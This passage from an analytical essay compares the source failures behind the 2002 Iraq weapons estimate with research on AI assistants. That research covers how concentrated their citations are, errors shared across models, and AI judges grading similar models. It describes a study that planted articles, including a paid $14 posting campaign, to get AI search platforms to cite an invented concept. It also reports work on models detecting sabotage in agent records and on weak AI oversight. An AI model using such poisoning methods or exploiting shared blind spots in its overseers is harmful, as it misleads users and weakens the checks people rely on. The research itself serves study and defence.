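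The forgeries do not settle this disagreement, because a fake sales agreement doesn't prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium. The answer depends on whether the other British sources were independent of the origin of the forgeries, which outsiders cannot check. Even the US government had this problem when, according to the commission, a foreign service claimed to have corroboration for the Niger deal but refused to identify its source.

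### Where tracing the sources would have helped

Including source lineage would have changed the estimate's statement about mobile laboratories more than any other. An accurate version would have cited one man whom US intelligence could not question, and one report each from two other people. That evidence could have justified suspicion, but hardly "high confidence". The agencies knew how to disclose this, since they had openly cited a single source in December 2000.

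Linking the fabrication warning to the original report would have kept the exile group's source out of the estimate and Powell's speech. A list of the sources behind the estimate would have shown the division chief in October 2002 how much of it depended on Curveball, which he says he learned only shortly before the speech. A record of which judgments relied on others would have shown that some of the confidence about chemical weapons also came from Curveball. CIA analysts could have found the shared error in October 2002, three months before the State of the Union address, if they had compared the Niger documents with the earlier reports. US agencies have since adopted stricter rules on describing sources.

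But tracing reports to their sources would not have shown that Curveball was lying. The CIA analysts most familiar with his reporting knew about several of the warnings and still believed him. McLaughlin's aide knew that without Curveball the agency would have only one other human source and "not much more". Tracing the remaining two sources in 2002 would not have ruled them out either, because one had not yet taken back his account and the other's informant was unknown. Both inquiries put much of the blame on a shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons, which the Senate committee called groupthink.

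The nuclear judgment would probably have survived as well. The uranium claim was not among the estimate's key judgments, and the State Department's dissent on it appeared about 60 pages away from the claim. Most agencies relied mainly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. They knew where that evidence came from but wrongly concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium.

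## Which sources AI assistants find and cite

The 2002 estimate on Iraq attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, when nearly all the reports came from one source, Curveball. An AI assistant's answer can mislead an analyst in a similar way. It usually lists citations, but most may lead to a few websites, or several pages may repeat one original report. The assistant may also give much the same list to every analyst who asks.

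### From a question to a citation

Assistants that search generally follow the same steps. The assistant rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, a search engine retrieves candidate documents, and a ranking program orders them. The language model then selects some and cites them in its answer.

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) examines how Asta, a research assistant for scientists built by the Allen Institute for AI, finds and cites papers. Asta turns a question into two queries. One searches about 108 million abstracts by keyword, and the other searches passages from more than 12 million full papers by meaning. Asta retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, keeps the 50 most relevant passages, extracts quotations and sorts them by theme. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it ten questions, its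 reports cited an average of about 26 papers each.

Rewriting a question before searching can narrow the range of sources found. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested this on three standard document collections, using a language model to rewrite the questions. Where the questions already used the right technical terms, the model replaced some of them, and the quality of the top ten results fell by 9.0%. Where the wording was poor, standardising the terms improved the results by 5.1%. Standardising may help each user, but it could also turn ten analysts' differently worded questions into the same search.

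Many assistants send several queries for one question. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of two for Claude and four for Grok. More queries bring in more candidate sources, but later steps can discard them. In a test described in *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), combining queries found more relevant documents, but the ranking program and the limit on how much text the model could read erased the gain.

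Search rankings favour some documents for reasons besides relevance. Asta depends on the Semantic Scholar database, whose ranking emphasises direct title matches and highly cited papers with recent dates. Asta is therefore less likely to find papers with few citations and cannot find papers that are not in the database.

How an assistant chooses which papers to cite is harder to observe. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found no relationship between how many relevant papers Asta retrieved and how many it cited. For half the questions, it cited more papers than it had listed as relevant, possibly because it can also cite a paper mentioned in a quotation, using only that paper's abstract. A reader who counts the quoted paper and the paper it mentions as separate sources may be counting one author's view of the evidence twice.

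Asking Asta the same question again four days later often produced different references. For one question, only 13 of the original 38 reappeared, while for another, 21 of 22 did. The test covered ten questions, all about the study of science itself, which is too few to estimate reliably how often references reappear. A reviewer who repeats an analyst's search to check an assessment may not see what the analyst saw. Two analysts who ask the same question may also get somewhat different evidence, which helps keep their judgments separate.

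The written summary can narrow the evidence further. Asta's reports contained about 74 in-text citations each, so a few papers could support much of the text. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared generative and traditional search on 11,000 real queries and found that biases in the choice of sources grew when the system wrote its answer. An analyst who reads only the summary can't see the earlier steps that shaped it.

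### Two ways to measure concentration

The Gini index measures how unevenly citations fall across the sources that appear. If there are n sources, xᵢ is the number of citations to source i, and x̄ is the mean number per source, then

Gini index = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄).

A value of 0 means every source gets the same number of citations, and a value close to 1 means a few sources get nearly all of them.

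The effective number of sources equals 1 divided by the sum of the sources' squared shares. It was about 1.06 for the reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories.

Competition regulators use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, to judge mergers (Carragher, 2026, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*).

Suppose an assistant writes a report on the missile deployment with 20 citations to seven sources, split 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The shares are 50%, 20%, 10% and four of 5%, and their squares add up to 0.31, so the effective number of sources is 1/0.31, or about 3.2. The analyst then discovers that the two most-cited sources, a newspaper and a think tank, repeat the same report. Counted as one source, they have a 70% share, which raises the sum of squares to 0.51 and lowers the effective number to about 2.0, although the page still lists seven sources.

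The Gini index for the original list is 0.49. An answer that cited two sources ten times each would have a Gini index of 0, which looks better, but its effective number of sources would be only 2. The Gini index measures how evenly citations are spread across the sources and doesn't account for how many sources there are.

### What the audits of AI search found

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI assistants with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in summer 2025 and from related questions that Google suggested. The assistants cited an average of 4.3 web pages per answer, while the first page of Google or Bing results listed an average of 10.3.

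Across all queries, however, every assistant had a lower Gini index than Google or Bing. About 37% of the websites in the data appeared only in the assistants' answers, and 38% appeared in both kinds of search. When an assistant cited a website that a traditional engine also listed, that website was most often the engine's top result.

So an analyst who reads one answer sees fewer sources than one who reads a page of search results, even though thousands of answers may together draw on a wider range of sites. The difference in evenness was small and was statistically significant for only three assistants. Of those three, Gemini cited no web source in 38% of its answers and Grok cited none in 82%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such low citation counts explain part of the difference.

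In *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit published in May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos used questions closer to policy work. They asked four AI assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, all of which people had previously asked an AI system. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Websites cited | Gini index | Sources judged machine-written |
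|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 3,964 | 0.648 | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 3,286 | 0.492 | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 1,750 | 0.563 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 2,369 | 0.595 | 14.7% |

ChatGPT cited the most websites, but its citations were also the most unevenly distributed (it had the highest Gini index), because it cited a few sites often and many rarely. For all four assistants together, the index was 0.68. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the websites were cited only once.

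Citations were unevenly distributed across websites, with a Gini index of 0.68, but the most-cited website, Wikipedia, received only 3.6% of them. The effective number of sources can't be lower than 1 divided by the largest share, so the four assistants used the equivalent of at least 27 equally cited websites. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the same questions through traditional search, so their audit can't show whether the assistants drew on a narrower range of sources than search would.

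Some systems' citations are much more concentrated than others'. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), one website received 27.1% of the citations in Baidu's Chinese AI overviews, while the top website in Google's English ones received 5.5%. Those shares alone imply that Baidu's effective number of websites is below 14 and Google's is at least 18. An analyst comparing one answer from each would still see lists of similar length, because Baidu's overviews cited 15.0 websites each on average and Google's cited 16.7.

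Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion than Zhang and colleagues. They ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, and found that AI search turned up significantly fewer little-known sources than traditional search and gave less varied responses. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they covered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five traditional results. The overviews also relied more on commercial health publishers, while the traditional results included more academic and government sites.

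Carragher compared the news outlets that five AI systems cite with the outlets people read, as measured by web traffic. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic, by the sum of squared shares. The effective number of outlets in Gemini's citations was therefore less than half the number in web traffic. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few citations.

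The AI systems' rankings of outlets also resembled one another more than they resembled the public's, as measured by traffic. A system's ranking typically correlated with the traffic ranking at 0.51. If traffic were all that two systems had in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51). They actually correlated at 0.65, so something besides popularity leads the systems to the same outlets.

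All of these audits tested public assistants on the open web. An agency's own assistant may search intercepts and informants' reports instead, and its citations could be more or less concentrated than those in the audits.

### Eleven models choosing from the same papers

An audit of live search can't easily separate the model's choice of sources from the search engine's. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) removed the search engine. The study used 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model received 30 of the papers at random and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The baseline was a random selection of the same number of papers from the same 30.

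All eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, cited certain papers more often than random choice would. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. The effective number of papers cited was 64 to 83 for the models and 110 for random choice. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared about 30 times.

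The models also largely preferred the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65, and it was only somewhat lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company. The models tended to prefer papers on core methods and theory to papers on applications. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when the team reworded all the abstracts, so it was responding to the abstracts' meaning rather than their wording.

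Eight human experts completed 53 of the tasks, and together they showed no such preference. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice. The models' figures on the same tasks ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. This is thin evidence about experts in general, because one person did 41 of the 53 tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that relevance alone can't explain the models' choices, because the experts would then have picked the same papers. That is plausible, but nobody scored whether the papers the models cited most were better or worse choices.

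The result depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. An analyst could therefore get a somewhat wider range of sources by asking for a long list, but would have more to read.

Using many models helped less. Spreading the tasks evenly over all eleven removed 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best mixture still had about 55% of the average model's excess overlap, and the best single model had about 60%. If models had similar shared preferences when choosing intelligence reports, which this study did not test, buying from several vendors would still leave much of the overlap.

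### Scientists who use AI

People can choose their own citations instead of accepting an assistant's, and the best evidence against narrowing comes from authors who do. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They inferred from the wording of abstracts when an author had started using a language model, and compared these adopters with similar authors who had not. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were also about four and a half months newer on average and had been cited slightly less often.

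Data on reading showed a similar pattern. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Afterwards, people who reached a large preprint server through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. These results suggest that AI steers researchers away from famous work, the opposite of what many observers had feared.

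Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause, since authors decide for themselves whether to use a language model. Their data also predate assistants that carry out long searches on their own. A bigger gap for the question of independence is that they measured the format, age and popularity of the works adopters cited, which doesn't show whether adopters cited the same works as one another.

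Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Among 41.3 million natural science papers, those that used AI covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than an equal-sized sample of other papers. Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for the others. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not.

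But Hao and colleagues mostly use "AI" to mean research methods such as neural networks, in papers going back to 1980. They found that these methods spread fastest in areas with plenty of data, which seems to explain much of the narrowing. The work citing a given AI paper covered slightly more ground than the work citing a non-AI paper. Their finding is a useful example of individuals gaining while the collective range shrinks, but it is weak evidence about assistants that find sources.

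The studies in this section also measured the range of sources at different levels. Zhang and colleagues found that single answers can draw on a narrow range of sources while the answers together draw on a broad one. The reverse can happen with people. Suppose ten analysts each cite five sources, two that everyone cites and three that nobody else does. The group's effective number of sources is about 10.9. With an assistant, each analyst cites eight sources, some of them new and obscure, but all ten cite the same eight. Each analyst's effective number has risen from 5 to 8, while the group's has fallen from 10.9 to 8. A researcher who looked only at individual reference lists would conclude that the assistant had broadened the analysts' reading.

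*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that AI search on a real news site spread readers' collective attention more widely but also increased the overlap in what they read.

Who makes the final choice of sources also matters. The models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment picked every reference, whereas the scientists in Kusumegi and colleagues' data could reject a suggestion or add a paper they already knew. The experiment better represents analysts who paste in an assistant's list, while the data on scientists better represent those who treat the list as leads, read the documents and search elsewhere.

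### Sources with a hidden common origin

Most of these figures count each website or paper as a separate source, as an analyst reading a list of citations might, so they overstate the effective number of sources when several share an origin. In Carragher's data, grouping news outlets by owner raised the measured concentration of traffic by a factor of 1.30 in the median country. Shared ownership is only a rough guide to shared origin, since two newspapers with the same owner may each send their own reporter.

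State control is a stronger reason to group outlets together. When users asked questions in a country's own language, AI systems cited its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did. The sample was small, with 2,961 citations from 16 countries, and Russia and China accounted for most of the effect. Still, an analyst who searches in the local language to find reporting closer to events may get more of the government's account instead.

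Machine-written pages raise a similar problem. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the text of 19,154 cited pages, and it judged about 16% to be machine-written. The true share may be higher, because in their checks the detector wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing machine-written news. A machine-written page may only recombine other pages that the assistant also cites, even if it is accurate. Readers would struggle to tell which pages are machine-written, because none of the 200 flagged pages the researchers inspected disclosed the use of AI.

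About 97% of the machine-written pages were outside the 25 most-cited websites. Copilot, which spread its citations most evenly, also cited the largest share of machine-written pages. An even spread of citations (a low Gini index) can therefore come from many weak pages as well as from many independent sources. One website with 28 machine-written pages described itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so an assistant that cited it was relying on another AI tool's research.

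People can also plant sources deliberately. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured which websites ten AI search platforms cited. The 20 most-cited websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the platform. Some platforms favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's assistant gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share that other platforms gave them. Many of the heavily cited websites let ordinary users publish. Of the 22 publishing platforms the team tried, a new account met little or moderate resistance on 15.

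The team then invented a concept with no earlier mention on the web and posted articles about it. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI platforms had cited the articles. After a platform's first citation, 62.9% of its answers about the concept cited the articles, and 32.2% repeated a distinctive detail from them. For an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Planted material thus seems to work best where little else exists, which is often the case for intelligence questions, such as those about a newly reported missile that may have only a few pages about it.

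Asking a second assistant can help. On average, two platforms shared only about a fifth of the websites in their combined top-20 lists, so a post that reaches one platform may not reach another. A second assistant offers less protection against someone who posts in many places. The small overlap is compatible with Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that models have similar preferences, because their models all chose from the same documents. Assistants may search different parts of the web and still favour the same documents when they find them.

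Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to run such a campaign for another invented topic, and it published 13 posts on five platforms. Within an hour, one AI platform had cited one of them. A single purchase isn't enough to tell how often this works. If an answer cited all 13 posts equally, the effective number of sources would be 13 counting by page, at most five by platform, and one by origin.

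## How far AI models make the same mistakes

An analyst who doubts an assistant's reading of the missile reports might put the same question to a model from another company. If the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, their agreement is weaker evidence that the reading is correct, as it would be with two human analysts. Researchers have measured this overlap in errors repeatedly since 2025 and usually found it substantial, but they disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the questions.

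### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of answers. One came from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Another came from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

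For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. An analyst comparing two models on Helm would therefore have seen them disagree, on average, in only 40% of the cases where both were wrong.

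Related models made the same errors more often. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's rate of matching errors, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Models of similar size also matched more often. But accurate models tended to make the same errors even when their companies and architectures differed, so an agency that buys the best model from each of two vendors may get less variety than it expects. Company names are also an unreliable guide to which models will make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

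The team also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). But if every ranking had been flawless, it would have been 75%, because all 20 firms would have turned away the same applicants. Agreement can come from shared knowledge as well as shared error, so a measure of shared error has to separate the two.

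### The outcome that all forecasters share

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise, and noted that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

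The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If two people each forecast a 30% chance of an event and it happens, both are 70 points too low, even if each picked the number at random.

To see how large this effect is, suppose that 40% of events happen, so the outcome has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Two forecasters pick numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04), unrelated to the events and to each other. Each forecaster's error then has a variance of 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. The two errors have only the outcome in common, so their covariance is 0.24, and their correlation is

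0.24 / 0.28 = 0.86.

Two forecasters who know nothing and share nothing would therefore look more alike than the three models did.

The models' forecasts had some skill, so a fairer baseline gives the imaginary forecasters some too. Suppose each gives events that happen a probability 30 points higher, on average, than events that don't, and the rest of the variation in their forecasts is still unrelated. The shared part of their errors then has a variance of 0.7² × 0.24, or about 0.118, and the correlation is 0.118 / (0.118 + 0.04), or about 0.75. The total variance of each error is 0.158, close to the 0.156 to 0.169 that Spiro's figures imply for the models. Forecasters about as accurate as these models could therefore have an error correlation close to 0.77 without sharing any mistakes beyond those due to the outcome itself.

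This baseline depends heavily on how much the unrelated part of the forecasts is assumed to vary. If that part had a standard deviation of 0.3, with the same total error, the baseline would fall to about 0.43, and a correlation of 0.77 would suggest a lot of shared error. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and do the same for people answering the same questions. The human range that Spiro cites comes from earlier research, and people look far more alike in other settings. For example, professional forecasters' errors on US economic growth correlated at 0.80 or more.

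Spiro is right that averaging these three models would reduce the squared error only a little, since the reduction depends on the raw correlation, whatever its cause. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault than the correlation.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

On multiple-choice tests, two models can also miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are unrelated. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so if their errors were unrelated across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3). Instead, both are wrong on about 15%, because their errors fall mainly on the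 hard questions. This alone gives their records of right and wrong answers a correlation of 0.30.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option about 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in real data. Garg had also worked on the earlier study. They argue that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first stating how much independent models would agree, and for which set of models and questions. They reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form,

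probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues then measured the correlation that remained after the formula had accounted for ability and difficulty. On Helm, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. It also shrank on the Hugging Face data.

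This result doesn't rule out shared errors, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because they all learned the same falsehood, the formula rates the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The correlation among these models looked like noise, but it reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

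Some shared structure remained in the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two clusters. The clusters lined up better with who had built the models and which family they belonged to than with their overall accuracy or the types of question they were good at. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models in the Helm data were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity. The safest reading of the leaderboard evidence is therefore that models with a common origin share more mistakes than other pairs do. The raw 60% overstates how much of the overlap comes from the models themselves.

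If a question is hard for every model, a second model won't help an analyst who wants a second opinion, whether the difficulty comes from the question or from the models' training. It may matter more to the analyst whether people find the same questions hard, because that determines whether a human reviewer would do better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides some evidence on this, and found that nine models gave about two votes' worth of independent information. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people.

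The nine models' majority vote was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across this task and two similar ones, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did.

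The models may have understood the label "contradiction" more broadly than people did, which could explain part of this gap. The correct answer was whatever most people had said, and about half of the mistakes that all nine models made came from using that label too freely.

### Newer models and larger panels

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but later work has found similar overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered each question five times. For every pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to give each question's wrong answers. It then measured how far the pair's shared wrong answers exceeded that baseline, on a scale from 0 (no excess) to 1 (the maximum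 possible).

They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected open-ended answers from every model to 100 unrelated prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. If one model's text helps the program shorten another's, the two texts share patterns of construction. After they corrected for how often each character appears, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning barely predicted the excess, which was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least. So two assistants that give noticeably different answers to open questions may still fail together on factual ones.

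The baseline in this study could be too low or too high. It uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions that most models miss can still inflate the excess. But a wrong answer that all 38 models give becomes part of the baseline, so it isn't counted as shared error.

Adding more models doesn't seem to solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same kinds of sentence-judging tasks as the nine-model panel. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. The paper also measured how well the models reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60-30-10 split between the labels. On that measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and the paper estimates that an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about 4.

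The multiple-choice format may itself create some overlap in errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest shared error pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers who include many small models in a study could mistake this preference for a shared belief.

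Shared training data is a likely cause of much of the remaining overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains in theory when that overlap can be removed. If a certain kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, the chance that a training set of N independent examples contains none of them is (1 − p) to the power N. For a one-in-a-thousand case, that chance is about 37% with a thousand examples and about 5% with three thousand. Models trained on a set without such cases all lack the evidence, so all of them may fail on those cases. Retraining on the same data won't fix this, though it does help with errors that vary randomly from one run to the next.

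The theory concerns simple classifiers and doesn't show how much the training data of commercial language models overlap. But it suggests that a second model will be least useful on subjects that few public documents cover, such as a newly deployed missile.

### What mixing models gains

Even so, a mixed group of models can do better than any one of them. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first answered separately and then discussed each question in a chat until they agreed. In one study they estimated the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs. A single model's typical estimate was off by a factor of about 3.0. Averaging three models' estimates reduced that to about 2.8, and discussion reduced it to about 2.5. Averaging cut the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared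 with the two-thirds expected if the models' errors had been unrelated and free of common bias.

Discussion also beat averaging in three other studies, in which the models reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast football results. The sabotage study most resembles oversight. It covered 50 records, half of which contained sabotage, and discussion made the models more suspicious of that half without raising false alarms on the rest. The improvements were fairly small compared with the variation between groups.

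In the jar and paper-review studies, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups made up of three copies of a single model gained nothing from discussion, unlike groups that mixed different models. An agency that has several copies of one assistant debate should therefore not expect the benefit that the mixed groups got. The experiment used small, cheap models and didn't test whether stronger ones still differ enough to correct one another.

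Mixed groups of people may gain more. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026), 25 models and 73 social scientists predicted which features of academic papers, singly or in pairs, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. The study scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the patterns in the data and 0 is what random guessing would achieve.

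| Task | Average person | Average model | 73 people pooled | 25 models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

The top row is the cleanest comparison because individual people and models scored about the same. Pooling raised the people's score by 0.173 and the models' by 0.059. The people's lead on single features also held in groups of equal size, from 2 to 25 members, so it wasn't due to there being more people than models. Of the three differences between the pooled scores, only the top row's was statistically significant. In the bottom row, people gained more from pooling but still scored lower than the models, which were much better individually. Whether an agency should prefer a diverse group of people therefore depends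 on how much better the models are at the task.

Choosing models for their differences can make a panel's errors more diverse without making it less accurate. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, each individually ranked in the top six, with models ranked 15th or lower. The panels' diversity of error rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. To find such replacements, an agency needs a set of past questions with known answers, which is easier to assemble for judging sentences than for intelligence analysis.

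Telling a model to be original is a weaker remedy. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions. When he asked for a life-changing book, they named the same one 73% of the time. When he told them to avoid the obvious answer, they mostly moved to the same second choice. These questions have no right answer, so the results show agreement rather than shared error. But an analyst who asks several assistants for rival explanations of a troop movement might get the same short list from all of them. Specific details about the user's situation did change the answers in Collier's test.

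### AI judges and the models they resemble

Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades a second model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. The second model gets 60 right, 55 of them on questions the judge also got right. Both models are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge then marks 55 right answers and 9 wrong ones as correct, for a score of 64. If the two models come from the same family and give the same wrong answer on 90% of the 15 questions, the score is nearly 69.

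Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used Helm models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise right answers that it had missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the same thing happens when a judge reads free-text answers and decides from its own knowledge whether they are right. They measured how alike two models are with a score called CAPA:

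CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would by chance both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for a chance agreement of 52%. If their observed agreement is 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unlike a simple correlation of right and wrong answers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

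Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions. Models that were more similar to a judge tended to get higher grades from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher grades were partly deserved, since better models resemble good judges by being right. But after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

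Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The criticism by Jo and colleagues applies most to this finding, because CAPA's estimate of chance agreement ignores both difficulty and tempting wrong answers. As models improve, a growing share of the questions they miss may have an especially plausible wrong answer, which would raise CAPA even if the models had nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues did check difficulty and found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions.

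The result about AI judges is less open to this objection, because a judge will accept a mistake it shares with the model it is judging, whatever the reason they share it. When an agency uses AI to check drafts that analysts wrote with another assistant, choosing a different vendor's model is therefore only a partial safeguard.

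## Groupthink and shared assumptions in the Iraqi and Israeli failures

AI models probably share many mistakes because they learned from much the same text. People share mistakes too, and critics often blame intelligence failures on groupthink. The word tends to cover three different causes. Analysts may feel pressure to agree, hold the same belief before they look at the evidence, or all see the same evidence.

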